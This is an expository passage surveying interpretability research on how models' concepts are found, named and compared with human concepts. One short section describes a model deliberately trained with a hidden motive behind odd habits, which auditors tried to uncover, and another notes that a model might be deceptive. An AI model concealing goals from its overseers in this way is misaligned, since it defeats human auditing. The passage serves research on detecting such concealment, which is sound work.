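Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, some far more often than others, and each autoencoder had the same number of features as there were directions. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true directions, although the fourth type did recover 99.9 percent of them when all were equally common.

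The bias towards common features matters to an evaluator looking for something rare. If a model has a category for covert threats that applies to one passage in a million, a dictionary with no feature for that category can still reconstruct the other passages very well.

On real models, the same researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions whose learning they had restricted. In the first, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values throughout training, so only the encoder could adapt. In the second, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each feature, were fixed.

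With the directions fixed, the best single feature predicted human labels with 70 percent accuracy, the same as in a fully trained dictionary. The restricted directions also came close to the fully trained dictionary on naming (0.88 compared with 0.90) and on editing facts. These results are a serious problem for those tests, but less so for the dictionaries, because a direction can stay within the 0.8 limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with whatever it needs to learn. The versions with fixed parts did clearly worse on editing and on reconstruction, explaining 58 to 60 percent of the variance rather than 85. Korznikov and colleagues use the results to criticize how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, and do not reject the method.

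In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model then wrote descriptions of the features and used them to judge which highlighted tokens had activated each one. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest model.

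Even a network with random weights turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can recover the word from them. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained models the activity spread more widely in later layers. The trained models therefore had different features, probably more abstract ones, but the naming score did not distinguish them from a feature for the word "the". An evaluator who reports that 90 percent of a model's features have good names should also report the percentage for a copy of the model with random weights.

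### Features that do nothing when changed

A feature can also have an accurate name but no effect on the model's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial languages whose rules they had written. In one of these languages, an operator comes before its arguments, as in "plus 3 4". The researchers found a feature that was active only when the sequence needed exactly one more expression, as it does after "plus 3".

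They then held the feature at a high, zero or negative strength while the model completed a sequence. If the model used the feature to decide when to stop, a high strength should have made it stop after one more expression. In all four reported examples, the model wrote the number of expressions the sequence needed, whatever the setting. In a simple fragment of English, they held an adjective feature at a range of strengths, and the proportion of adjectives in the output hardly changed.

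These models had only two layers, and they may also have encoded the same information in other features, as BERT does with gender. The results do not show that such features are common in large models, where amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature had an obvious effect. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that features chosen only for how well they fit their labels were surprisingly good at producing the labelled concept. An evaluator therefore has to test each feature she relies on.

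Menon and colleagues found that success also depended heavily on technical settings. When they replaced activations with reconstructions, the model of the operator language still wrote valid sequences more than 99 percent of the time with one scaling method, but never with another.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Many researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would eventually find the true parts of a model's computation. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against this hope in 2024. He called its underlying assumption the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network works by manipulating directions that each have a specific function, so any mechanism inside it can be usefully described in terms of those directions. In its most ambitious form, the hypothesis also holds that each direction stands for one concept people can understand.

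Smith's main objection is that a network can do things it doesn't explicitly represent. A chess program that chooses moves by searching ahead might bring its queen out early in game after game, although no part of the program stores a rule about queens. The habit is real and helps predict the program's play, but anyone looking for an "early queen" component would fail to find one. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If a language model's goals are like this habit, a complete dictionary of the model's features could leave them out.

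He has since put more weight on a second argument. If a model understands "horse" by activating a horse feature, someone still has to explain what makes that feature represent horses. The explanation must lie in how the rest of the network produces and uses the feature, so researchers should work out what the parts do before deciding what they represent.

He also notes that if there were a true set of features, a large enough dictionary should converge on it, and that he knew of no sign of this even in toy models. The splitting and combining that Leask and colleagues report are consistent with his doubts. Defenders can answer that the true features exist but people cannot interpret them, or that today's autoencoders are too crude to find them. Smith thinks evidence could count against the hypothesis, such as a structure that is useful to the model but is not a single direction. The circle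 of weekdays is a candidate. A defender could widen the definition of a feature to include circles, but the hypothesis would then predict less.

The dictionaries are still useful. Smith accepts that people find them valuable for exploring and debugging models, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A feature can suggest a category that an evaluator would never have listed, which she can then test with new examples, rival categories and interventions. This works even if another dictionary would divide the same activations differently.

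### Measuring what the names leave out

An evaluator who describes a model by its named features should also report how much the names fail to cover. The first gap is whatever the dictionary does not reconstruct. Researchers usually report explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

A dictionary that scores 0.85 misses 15 percent of the variance, and making it larger helps less and less. In the dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained for GPT-2, going from 768 to 98,304 features lowered the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling lowered it only from 1.21 to 1.14.

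Even a small error can affect the output, so the researchers also ran GPT-2 on the reconstructions. The largest dictionary preserved 97 percent of the predictive ability that GPT-2 loses when its activations are replaced with their average. The remaining 3 percent may be spread unevenly across inputs. On inputs that activated the larger dictionary's "make sure" feature, the 768-feature dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the rise for the larger dictionary. Looking for inputs with unusually large errors is therefore one way to find missing categories.

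The second gap consists of features without a stable name. An evaluator could measure it by having several language models name each feature from different samples of passages. She would keep a name only if the models agree on its meaning and it predicts whether the feature activates on new passages, including near misses. She could then rebuild the activations using only the features with stable names. Suppose the full dictionary preserves 97 percent of the model's predictive ability and the named features preserve 75 percent. Then 22 points depend on features without a stable name and 3 on what the dictionary missed. Counting the unnamed features could be misleading, because a few of them may account for much of the model's predictive ability. The naming procedure may also miss a suitable name, so a missing name is weak evidence that the feature lies beyond human concepts.

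The third gap is between the explanation and the output. In image classification, an explanation often consists of a few concepts and a weight for how much each one matters to a class. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test how well they can calculate the model's output from that explanation. They multiply each concept's strength by its weight, add up the results for each class, and compare the totals with the model's actual scores.

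Earlier measures often relied too much on computation outside the explanations they were testing. One rebuilt the activation from the concepts and ran it through the model's own final layer, so it never used the weights shown to people as the explanation. When Kumar and Ahuja randomised those weights, the measure still gave a perfect match. Another used an extra network with a million parameters, trained to predict the output from the concepts. In one version, this network's prediction matched the model's top choice 9 percent of the time for a perfect explanation and 98 percent for a completely random one.

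Kumar and Ahuja's own measure detected the randomised weights, but only because it compared the rankings of all the classes. The top-ranked class still matched 97.5 percent of the time, while the correlation between the two rankings fell from 1.00 to 0.13. By this measure, many explanations with appealing pictures are unfaithful to the model. However, they studied only the final layer of image models, where the model's actual calculation is also a weighted sum. Earlier in a network, a faithful set of concepts might do badly on the same test because later layers combine the concepts in more complicated ways.

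An explanation can also account for a model's output without helping a reader. To test whether explanations help, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model explanations of a text classifier, along with examples of its decisions, then asked it to predict the classifier's decisions on new texts that came without explanations. One method scored better than a rival on several conventional measures but produced less useful concepts. In one setup, the researchers named each concept by choosing the best match from a list of labels proposed by another language model, which has the same problem as Network Dissection's fixed list.

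### Building the concepts in

Developers can train a model to use human concepts instead of searching for them in a finished model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of labelled concepts, such as "whiskers" and "tail", and then predicts the answer, such as "cat", from those concepts alone. If the set lacks something the task needs, accuracy falls. Many developers therefore add a sidechannel, which bypasses the concepts and carries other information to the final step.

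A model with a sidechannel could ignore its concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this by replacing the sidechannel's content with something that does not depend on the input. Their score is the share of predictions that stay the same:

$$\text{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\,y_x = \bar{y}_x\,]\big]$$

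Here $y_x$ is the normal prediction and $\bar{y}_x$ is the prediction without information from the sidechannel. If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the score is 0.6. Debot and Marra report that leading models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on their sidechannels, and that penalizing this reliance during training reduces it. The score needs a baseline, because if 90 percent of the pictures show cats, a model that predicts "cat" whenever it loses its sidechannel will still make the same prediction most of the time.

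A model may still need the sidechannel even when its list of concepts is complete. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A final step that only adds up weighted concepts cannot express this rule, so the model has to get the answer through the sidechannel.

Information can also leak through the concept values. A model might give "whiskers" a value of 0.91 for cats and 0.97 for tigers. Both count as "yes", but the final step can use the difference to tell the animals apart, which is a distinction the label does not mention. Turning off the sidechannel would not reveal this leak, because the extra information never went through it. Rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 would reveal it, because the model could no longer tell cats from tigers in this way.

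*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a fairly large language model that the company Guide Labs trained with this approach, using more than 33,000 concepts. An automatic system drew the concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens with them. The model's score for each possible next token divides exactly into contributions from these concepts and from everything else. According to Guide Labs, Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The company also reports that larger models of this kind predict the concepts more accurately and that more of each prediction comes through them.

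These are a developer's claims about its own product, and the exact division applies only to the last step. A "legal terminology" value could still carry information about the writer's mood as well. An evaluator could check for this as Klein did with the restaurant reviews, by changing a passage's mood but not its legal terminology and seeing whether the value changes.

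## Searching for concepts that humans lack

A list of 33,000 concepts can still omit distinctions that no person has ever drawn. Researchers disagree about how many such distinctions to expect in a model. Some think that all capable models tend towards the concepts people already have, either because of the world itself or because they train on human text. Others expect models to also form concepts that people lack.

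### Reasons to expect shared concepts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave the first view its best-known form in 2021 with his natural abstraction hypothesis. He observes that most details of a thing stop mattering at a distance. The position of one molecule in a gas soon makes no predictable difference to anything else, while the temperature and pressure affect everything the gas touches. A person or a neural network that has to predict what the gas will do should therefore track temperature and pressure and ignore the rest. Wentworth hypothesizes that many different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that many human concepts are such summaries.

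Training on human text is a separate reason to expect models to share human concepts. The people who wrote the text sort animals into horses and cows, so a model that sorts them the same way will predict their sentences better. This would be true even if the division were only a local custom.

A model that has never seen human data can help separate the two reasons. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing itself. Thomas McGrath and others reported in 2022 that probes could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. This favours Wentworth's explanation, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy. But it shows only that the concepts could be decoded, not that AlphaZero used them. Chess is also a small domain with fixed rules, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

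### Do models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that models' activations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one learns from pictures and another from text, because they are all approaching a shared statistical model of reality. To test this, researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the matching captions, then compare how the two models arrange the items in activation space.

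*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can score higher on such comparisons without being more alike. Many similarity measures rise with the number of entries in an activation, even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

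To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of the scores exceed, and use it as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

Suppose two small models have a similarity score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and two large models have a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The large models have the higher raw score, but their corrected score is lower, at 0.17 compared with 0.20 for the small models.

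The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. One standard measure compares how the two models arrange all the items. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many they share. Two unrelated models would share about 1 percent, since each item has 1,023 possible neighbours. This measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85.

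The more capable models therefore agreed increasingly about which items are close together, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which models converge on local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on all the distances would also agree on the neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the contrast between strong local and weak global agreement is hard to interpret. The global measures may have fallen because they cover the whole arrangement or because they depend on distances, so this follow-up study tests relations and distances separately at both scales.

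Two models can agree about which things are neighbours without sharing a concept. Both could place a Shetland pony near other ponies but differ on whether a zebra or a rocking horse falls under "horse". The agreement is also between models rather than between models and people, and two models might even agree on a distinction that people do not make, as Pierucci and colleagues point out. Some of the vision models, such as CLIP, also learned from human captions.

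### Distinctions without a human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues call a distinction a xeno-representation if a model represents and uses it but people have no adequate concept for it. They divide everything a model represents into a part that people can relate to their own concepts and a remainder, which they call the xeno-semantic space. They expect the first part to be large because language models learn mostly from human writing, but nothing in the design of a neural network requires the remainder to be empty.

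A xeno-representation would have to resist explanation even after people had found it, so being unfamiliar is not enough. Nobody has met a mermaid, but people understand the concept because they know what a woman and a fish are. Similarly, a model might propose a scientific hypothesis that no person would have thought of but that any specialist can follow.

One of their imagined examples is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, a legal exception that changes how a rule applies, and a late step in a program that changes its result. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be using a more exact concept that covers only some violated expectations, for reasons nobody can state.

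Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers keep finding familiar concepts because those are mostly what they look for, and that even the features of a sparse autoencoder usually count as successes only when someone can name them. This is a fair objection to treating the published results as a complete account of what models contain. It removes one reason for thinking that xeno-representations are rare, but it is not evidence that they exist.

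The definition also depends on whose concepts count and what makes a human concept "adequate". Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can learn the difference quickly. A radiologist sees distinctions in a scan that a patient does not. If any person's concepts count, and people may learn new ones, a distinction that seems alien today may become an ordinary technical term.

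### What the counting argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model's activations have more possible properties than people could ever describe. They count any set of possible activations as a property, and any finite string of symbols as a description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. All finite strings can go into one numbered list, shortest first.

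If there are infinitely many possible activations, however, no numbered list can include every set of them. Given any numbered list of sets, we can number some of the activations and build a new set that includes activation 1 exactly when the first set leaves it out, activation 2 exactly when the second set leaves it out, and so on. The new set differs from every set on the list, so the list is incomplete. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

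The proof is sound, but it concerns possible properties and would apply equally well to the possible temperatures of a cup of tea. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a model uses almost none of these possible properties. They require a representation to reliably track something and take part in the computation, and they leave it to experiment to find out which properties meet that standard.

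A trained network's weights and code are a finite description of everything it computes, so any distinction it draws already has a description. That description may contain billions of numbers and explain nothing to a reader. Under the argument, "activations that score above 3 along this direction" also counts as a description, even if nobody knows what the direction stands for. So a distinction can have a description without people being able to understand it.

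Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, so the number of possible activations is finite. Two units that can each take 256 values have 65,536 joint states and $2^{65{,}536}$ possible properties. In principle, a person could describe any of these properties by listing the states it includes. Pierucci and colleagues accept that for real networks the argument becomes one about the length of descriptions. Counting the possible properties cannot show whether the few that a trained model uses have short, familiar descriptions.

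### Finding a structure before naming it

Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose experiments in which a researcher first looks for a direction, region or other pattern that recurs across prompts and data sets. She then intervenes on it and checks, against controls, for a specific and repeatable effect. She tries to name the pattern only after these steps. It becomes a candidate xeno-representation if it stays stable while the names produced by different methods are weak or keep changing.

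The effect need not be meaningful to people either. In a hypothetical example, activating a pattern makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". Pierucci and colleagues recommend testing each candidate on new data with a procedure fixed in advance.

The first two conditions are the usual standards for showing that a model uses something. The third is much harder to interpret, because a proposed name can fail to fit a pattern for several reasons. The pattern may be a mixture of two ordinary concepts, or an artefact of the dictionary that produced it, like a feature for "blue square". The language model that proposed the names may also have named the patterns poorly. A better test would give people examples of the pattern, with feedback, and check whether they learn to sort new cases. If they do, they have at least part of the concept, even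 without a word for it.

Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed xeno-representation. All the examples in their catalogue are hypothetical, and at least one does not fit the definition, since they say that people could describe it completely. The closest real precedents they give are models of smell, touch and animal sounds. One network arranges molecules in a map that predicts both how they smell and how distantly related animals respond to them. Such a map is useful before anyone names its dimensions, but nobody has shown that people could not learn to name them.

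### Detecting a gap among known concepts

An evaluator may notice that a concept is missing from her list before she knows what it is. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs of a missing concept in the relations among the concepts she already has.

They illustrate the idea with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But if the traveller goes down into the ocean, both distances shrink. The traveller has no concept of depth, which changes how the two distances are related.

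To test for this in a network, the researchers compare three directions at a time. Two come from a concept bottleneck model trained on known concepts, $r$ and $l$. The third, $j$, comes from a sparse autoencoder and has no label. If $Z$ is the similarity between the two known concepts and $S$ is the similarity of each to the unlabelled direction, the three are "frustrated" when

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

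Suppose the two polar distances have a similarity of −0.6 to each other, and depth has a similarity of −0.5 to each of them. The product of depth's two similarities is +0.25. The distances oppose each other, though one might expect them to go together because both oppose depth. The strength of the frustration is 0.25.

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two directions by the angle between them, but this counts every difference equally, including those irrelevant to the task. Parisini and colleagues train a third, ordinary classifier and use its gradients to give more weight to differences that would change its prediction. Suppose the prediction depends only on the first entry of an activation. The directions (1, 2) and (1, −3) have a dot product of 1 − 6 = −5, so they look opposed. Counting only the first entry gives 1 × 1 = 1, so they agree for this task. The method averages such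 weights over inputs near the classifier's decision boundary, where a small change is most likely to change the prediction.

The weighted score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one in 50 simulations of each, while the ordinary score did not reliably distinguish them. The researchers then generated 600 artificial data sets, varying whether the hidden concepts supported or opposed the relations among the known ones. Concept bottleneck models were less accurate when the hidden concepts opposed those relations, but the task was no harder for ordinary classifiers, which could use the hidden concepts.

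Two other tests used real data. The first used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts. The hidden concept was sentiment intensity, which increases with both. The second used photographs of gulls and terns, with white upper parts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the hidden one. In both tests, the frustration between the two known concepts fell when the researchers added the hidden concept to the model's list.

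This evidence is modest. The result barely passed the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.0488 in each test) and came from ten overlapping splits of the same data. The researchers also chose triples they already knew to be frustrated. An evaluator would want to know whether adding an unrelated third concept lowers the score as much.

A frustrated triple can also arise without any contradiction or missing concept, since three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another, as the shares of a budget often are. The score is more useful as a hint about where to look. In both real tests, it detected a familiar human concept that the researchers had left out, so it has yet to lead anyone to a concept that people lack.

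### New words

If a model has an unfamiliar concept, people will need a way to talk about it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that this calls for new words, because existing words carry human meanings. Someone who finds that a model separates "good" answers from "bad" ones may assume that it judges them as people do. A new word would not invite that assumption. In their view, a useful new word has to be general enough to apply in many situations but precise enough to have a definite meaning. People could also use new words to teach a model a human concept that it does not reliably pick up from ordinary instructions.

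Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord developed a way to do this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). The researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary, represented by its own list of numbers. They then train the model on requests that contain the word, paired with answers that show the intended concept, such as flattery or very short answers. Training changes only those numbers, so the word has to rely on distinctions the model can already make.

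The researchers next ask the model what the word means. One word came from examples of incorrect answers, and the model described it in terms of answers that lack completeness, coherence or meaning. The researchers check each definition by substituting it for the new word in a request and measuring whether the answers still show the concept. If the answers do, the definition works as an instruction to the model.

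A definition can pass this test and still mislead a person. One model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on single-sentence answers. Asking that model for "a lack answer" made its answers much shorter, and the same request worked on a different model. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Everyone understands the concept here, which is brevity, and only the model's association of it with "lack" is strange. This is a well-tested example of a difference between human and machine vocabularies, but not of a concept that people don't have.

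People chose most of the concepts in these experiments in advance. To name one of a model's own concepts, a researcher could take training examples for a new word from inputs that strongly activate an unnamed feature. She would then have to test whether people can also use the word correctly.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a concept from examples, without a word for it. Lisa Schut, Kim and others tested this with concepts from AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They started from positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, then looked for directions along which the activations for the preferred line scored higher than those for the alternative. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

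The researchers kept a candidate concept only if another network could learn it and it was novel. To test whether it could be learned, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. To test novelty, they compared activations from AlphaZero's own games with activations from games between strong human players, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from the human games did.

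Four leading grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions without help, then studied similar positions with AlphaZero's moves shown, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each round had only about a dozen positions, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct move.

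The study had four players and no comparison group, so the gains are hard to attribute to the particular concepts. The grandmasters may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would help to rule this out. Even so, the evidence is stronger than the falling probe scores that Lomasov and colleagues interpreted as evidence of alien chess concepts. Schut and her colleagues identified specific directions and showed that positions chosen with them could teach another network.

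If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, then people could understand them, even though they were new. Successfully teaching a concept is therefore evidence that it is not a xeno-representation in the strict sense. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the examples might have been badly chosen or the lessons too short.

A language model could take a more active part in teaching people. In 2025, Kim, Hewitt, Neel Nanda and others proposed agentic interpretability, in which the model converses with a user, works out what the user already understands, and adapts its explanations. They accept that this gives a less complete picture than examining the model's internals, and that it suits high-stakes cases poorly if the model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies shape the explanation. Testing the user on new cases before and after the conversation,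 as the grandmasters were tested, would at least show whether the user had learned anything.

### Turning activations into sentences

A natural-language autoencoder produces a written description of an activation directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the method, which uses three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study. The second receives an activation from the first and writes a text about it. The third tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

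This method is like a sparse autoencoder that uses a paragraph instead of a list of features. Nobody has to specify the concepts in advance, and the text can express relations that a list cannot. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the text indicated that the model was planning to end the line with "rabbit".

Anthropic also tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Investigators who could read the generated texts identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, without access to the training data that had implanted it. Those with other tools succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

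The texts are sometimes false. One included the claim that a passage contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. It is easy to catch such an error by checking the passage, but harder to catch a false statement about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

Training for accurate reconstruction cannot guarantee true descriptions, because the second and third copies could learn a code in which a text about dogs stands for an activation from a recipe. Experiments on the open model Qwen2.5-7B show that this is a practical problem. When an autoencoder began training with deliberately implausible descriptions, 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible, but it rebuilt activations almost as well as one that began with plausible descriptions.

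The method is also badly suited to finding concepts that people lack, because its output is always ordinary language. If an activation contains a distinction with no name, the text may use the nearest human term, omit the distinction, or encode it in wording that a reader would miss. Only omitting it would necessarily make the reconstruction worse. Activations with large reconstruction errors could therefore be worth searching, although a text that was too short would produce the same error.

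### What a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, asks which parts of an activation the model can put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers find a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They do this by measuring how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, and averaging over many positions in a thousand prompts:

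$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last-layer activation at position $t'$, which is the same as $t$ or later. Averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to output "lightning" from the effects of any one prompt. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

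At most 10 percent of an activation's variance lies in the J-space, but that part has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split the activation patterns for items such as soccer and rugby into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the outside parts, scaled to the same size.

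Much of the other 90 percent is evidently information about matters that people describe every day, rather than alien concepts. The patterns for soccer and rugby came from prompts about those words, and about 93 percent of their variance typically lay outside the J-space. Anthropic also reports that when its researchers prevented the model from using the J-space, it could still speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar.

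A further experiment shows that a model can use a human category even when the word for it doesn't appear among the J-space readings. The researchers gave the model a passage set in the past and asked it either to continue the text or to say when the events took place. The word "past" appeared among the readings only when the model was asked about the time. The continuation was still in the past tense, so the model must have used information about tense in both cases. An evaluator who searched only the J-space would have missed the category when the model was continuing the text.

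The method can only name concepts that fit into a single token. "Prompt injection", a term for hidden instructions planted in a model's input, shows up as two separate words that the reader has to connect. The readings also list words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several thoughts. In roughly the first third of the layers, most readings are noise.

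Some readings in the later layers make no sense to the researchers either. They do not know whether these are errors of the method, concepts without a one-token name, or something real that they fail to recognise. Pierucci and colleagues propose a programme that could help distinguish these possibilities. If the same strange words kept appearing together in new contexts, and changing them had the same specific effect each time, they would be unlikely to be noise. Researchers could then collect the passages in which the words appear and test whether people can learn to recognise new passages of the same kind.

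## Checking whether human tests measure the same thing in models

Many evaluations don't look inside the model. Researchers give it an exam, questionnaire or sorting task that teachers or psychologists designed for people, and interpret its score as they would a person's. Other researchers compare a model's whole arrangement of concepts with a human one and report their similarity as a single number. Both methods start from human categories.

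### Comparing two arrangements of animals

Representational similarity analysis is a method from neuroscience that can compare a model with a person even though no entry in the model's activation corresponds to a particular neuron in the person's brain. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes each system by the distances between its responses to a set of items. The distances can come from activations, brain scans or people's ratings of how different two items are. The researcher then checks whether pairs that are far apart in one system are also far apart in the other.

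In an invented example, the items are a horse, a dolphin, a chicken and a penguin, which make six pairs. People sort mainly by whether an animal is a mammal or a bird, so they place the two mammals close together and the two birds close together. Model A sorts mainly by habitat, so it places the two land animals close together and the two swimmers close together. Model B sorts by mammal or bird, as people do. The table gives the distance between the animals in each pair, with its rank from nearest to farthest in brackets.

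| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse, dolphin | 0.2 (1) | 0.5 (3) | 0.1 (1) |
| chicken, penguin | 0.3 (2) | 0.6 (4) | 0.2 (2) |
| horse, chicken | 0.6 (3) | 0.1 (1) | 0.8 (5) |
| dolphin, penguin | 0.7 (4) | 0.2 (2) | 0.9 (6) |
| horse, penguin | 0.8 (5) | 0.8 (5) | 0.5 (3) |
| dolphin, chicken | 0.9 (6) | 0.9 (6) | 0.6 (4) |

Researchers often compare such lists by rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$, and there are $n$ pairs, then

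$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Model A's ranks differ from people's by 2 for four pairs and by 0 for the other two. The squared differences add up to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 96/210, or about 0.54. The score is moderate because a horse and a penguin differ in both kind and habitat, so grouping by either one puts them far apart. Model B also scores 0.54, although it groups the animals exactly as people do and differs only in which mammal is farthest from which bird.

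As in Othello, the useful cases are those where the rival categories give different answers. Here those are the first four pairs, in which the animals share a kind or a habitat but not both. On those pairs alone, Model A's correlation with people is −0.6 and Model B's is 1.

The similarity score can also mislead when two networks compute the same thing. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both compute a complicated feature can score as less similar to each other than to a network that computes only simple features, because simple features dominate the distances. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses small linear networks whose internal arrangement can change without changing their output. Similarity scores between these networks fluctuate unpredictably, even when the networks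 compute the same function.

### Odd-one-out judgements

Psychologists often measure similarity by showing people three things and asking which is the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to two models, using 1,854 everyday objects. GPT-3.5 received short descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision received pictures. There are about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so the researchers used 4.7 million of them and compared the results with a similar number of human judgements.

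For each respondent, the researchers described every object by 66 numbers, chosen so that objects the respondent had treated as alike got similar numbers. These numbers predicted 57 percent of GPT-3.5's choices on new sets, 63 percent of Gemini's and 64 percent of people's, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Each respondent's choices therefore followed a pattern, but the results don't show whether the patterns agree, because each set of numbers was tested only on the respondent it came from.

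The evidence on agreement comes from what the 66 dimensions seemed to stand for. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red and tubular things, while only the models had separate ones for vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues point out that people can recognise a vegetable but may treat it as food in this task. People also named the dimensions by looking at the objects that scored highest, so the names could be wrong in the ways already seen with Network Dissection.

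In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined activations instead of choices. They showed language models descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a new description without its word. They treated the activation from which a model predicts the missing word as the model's representation of the concept. With 24 examples, Llama 3 70B predicted the right word 89 percent of the time.

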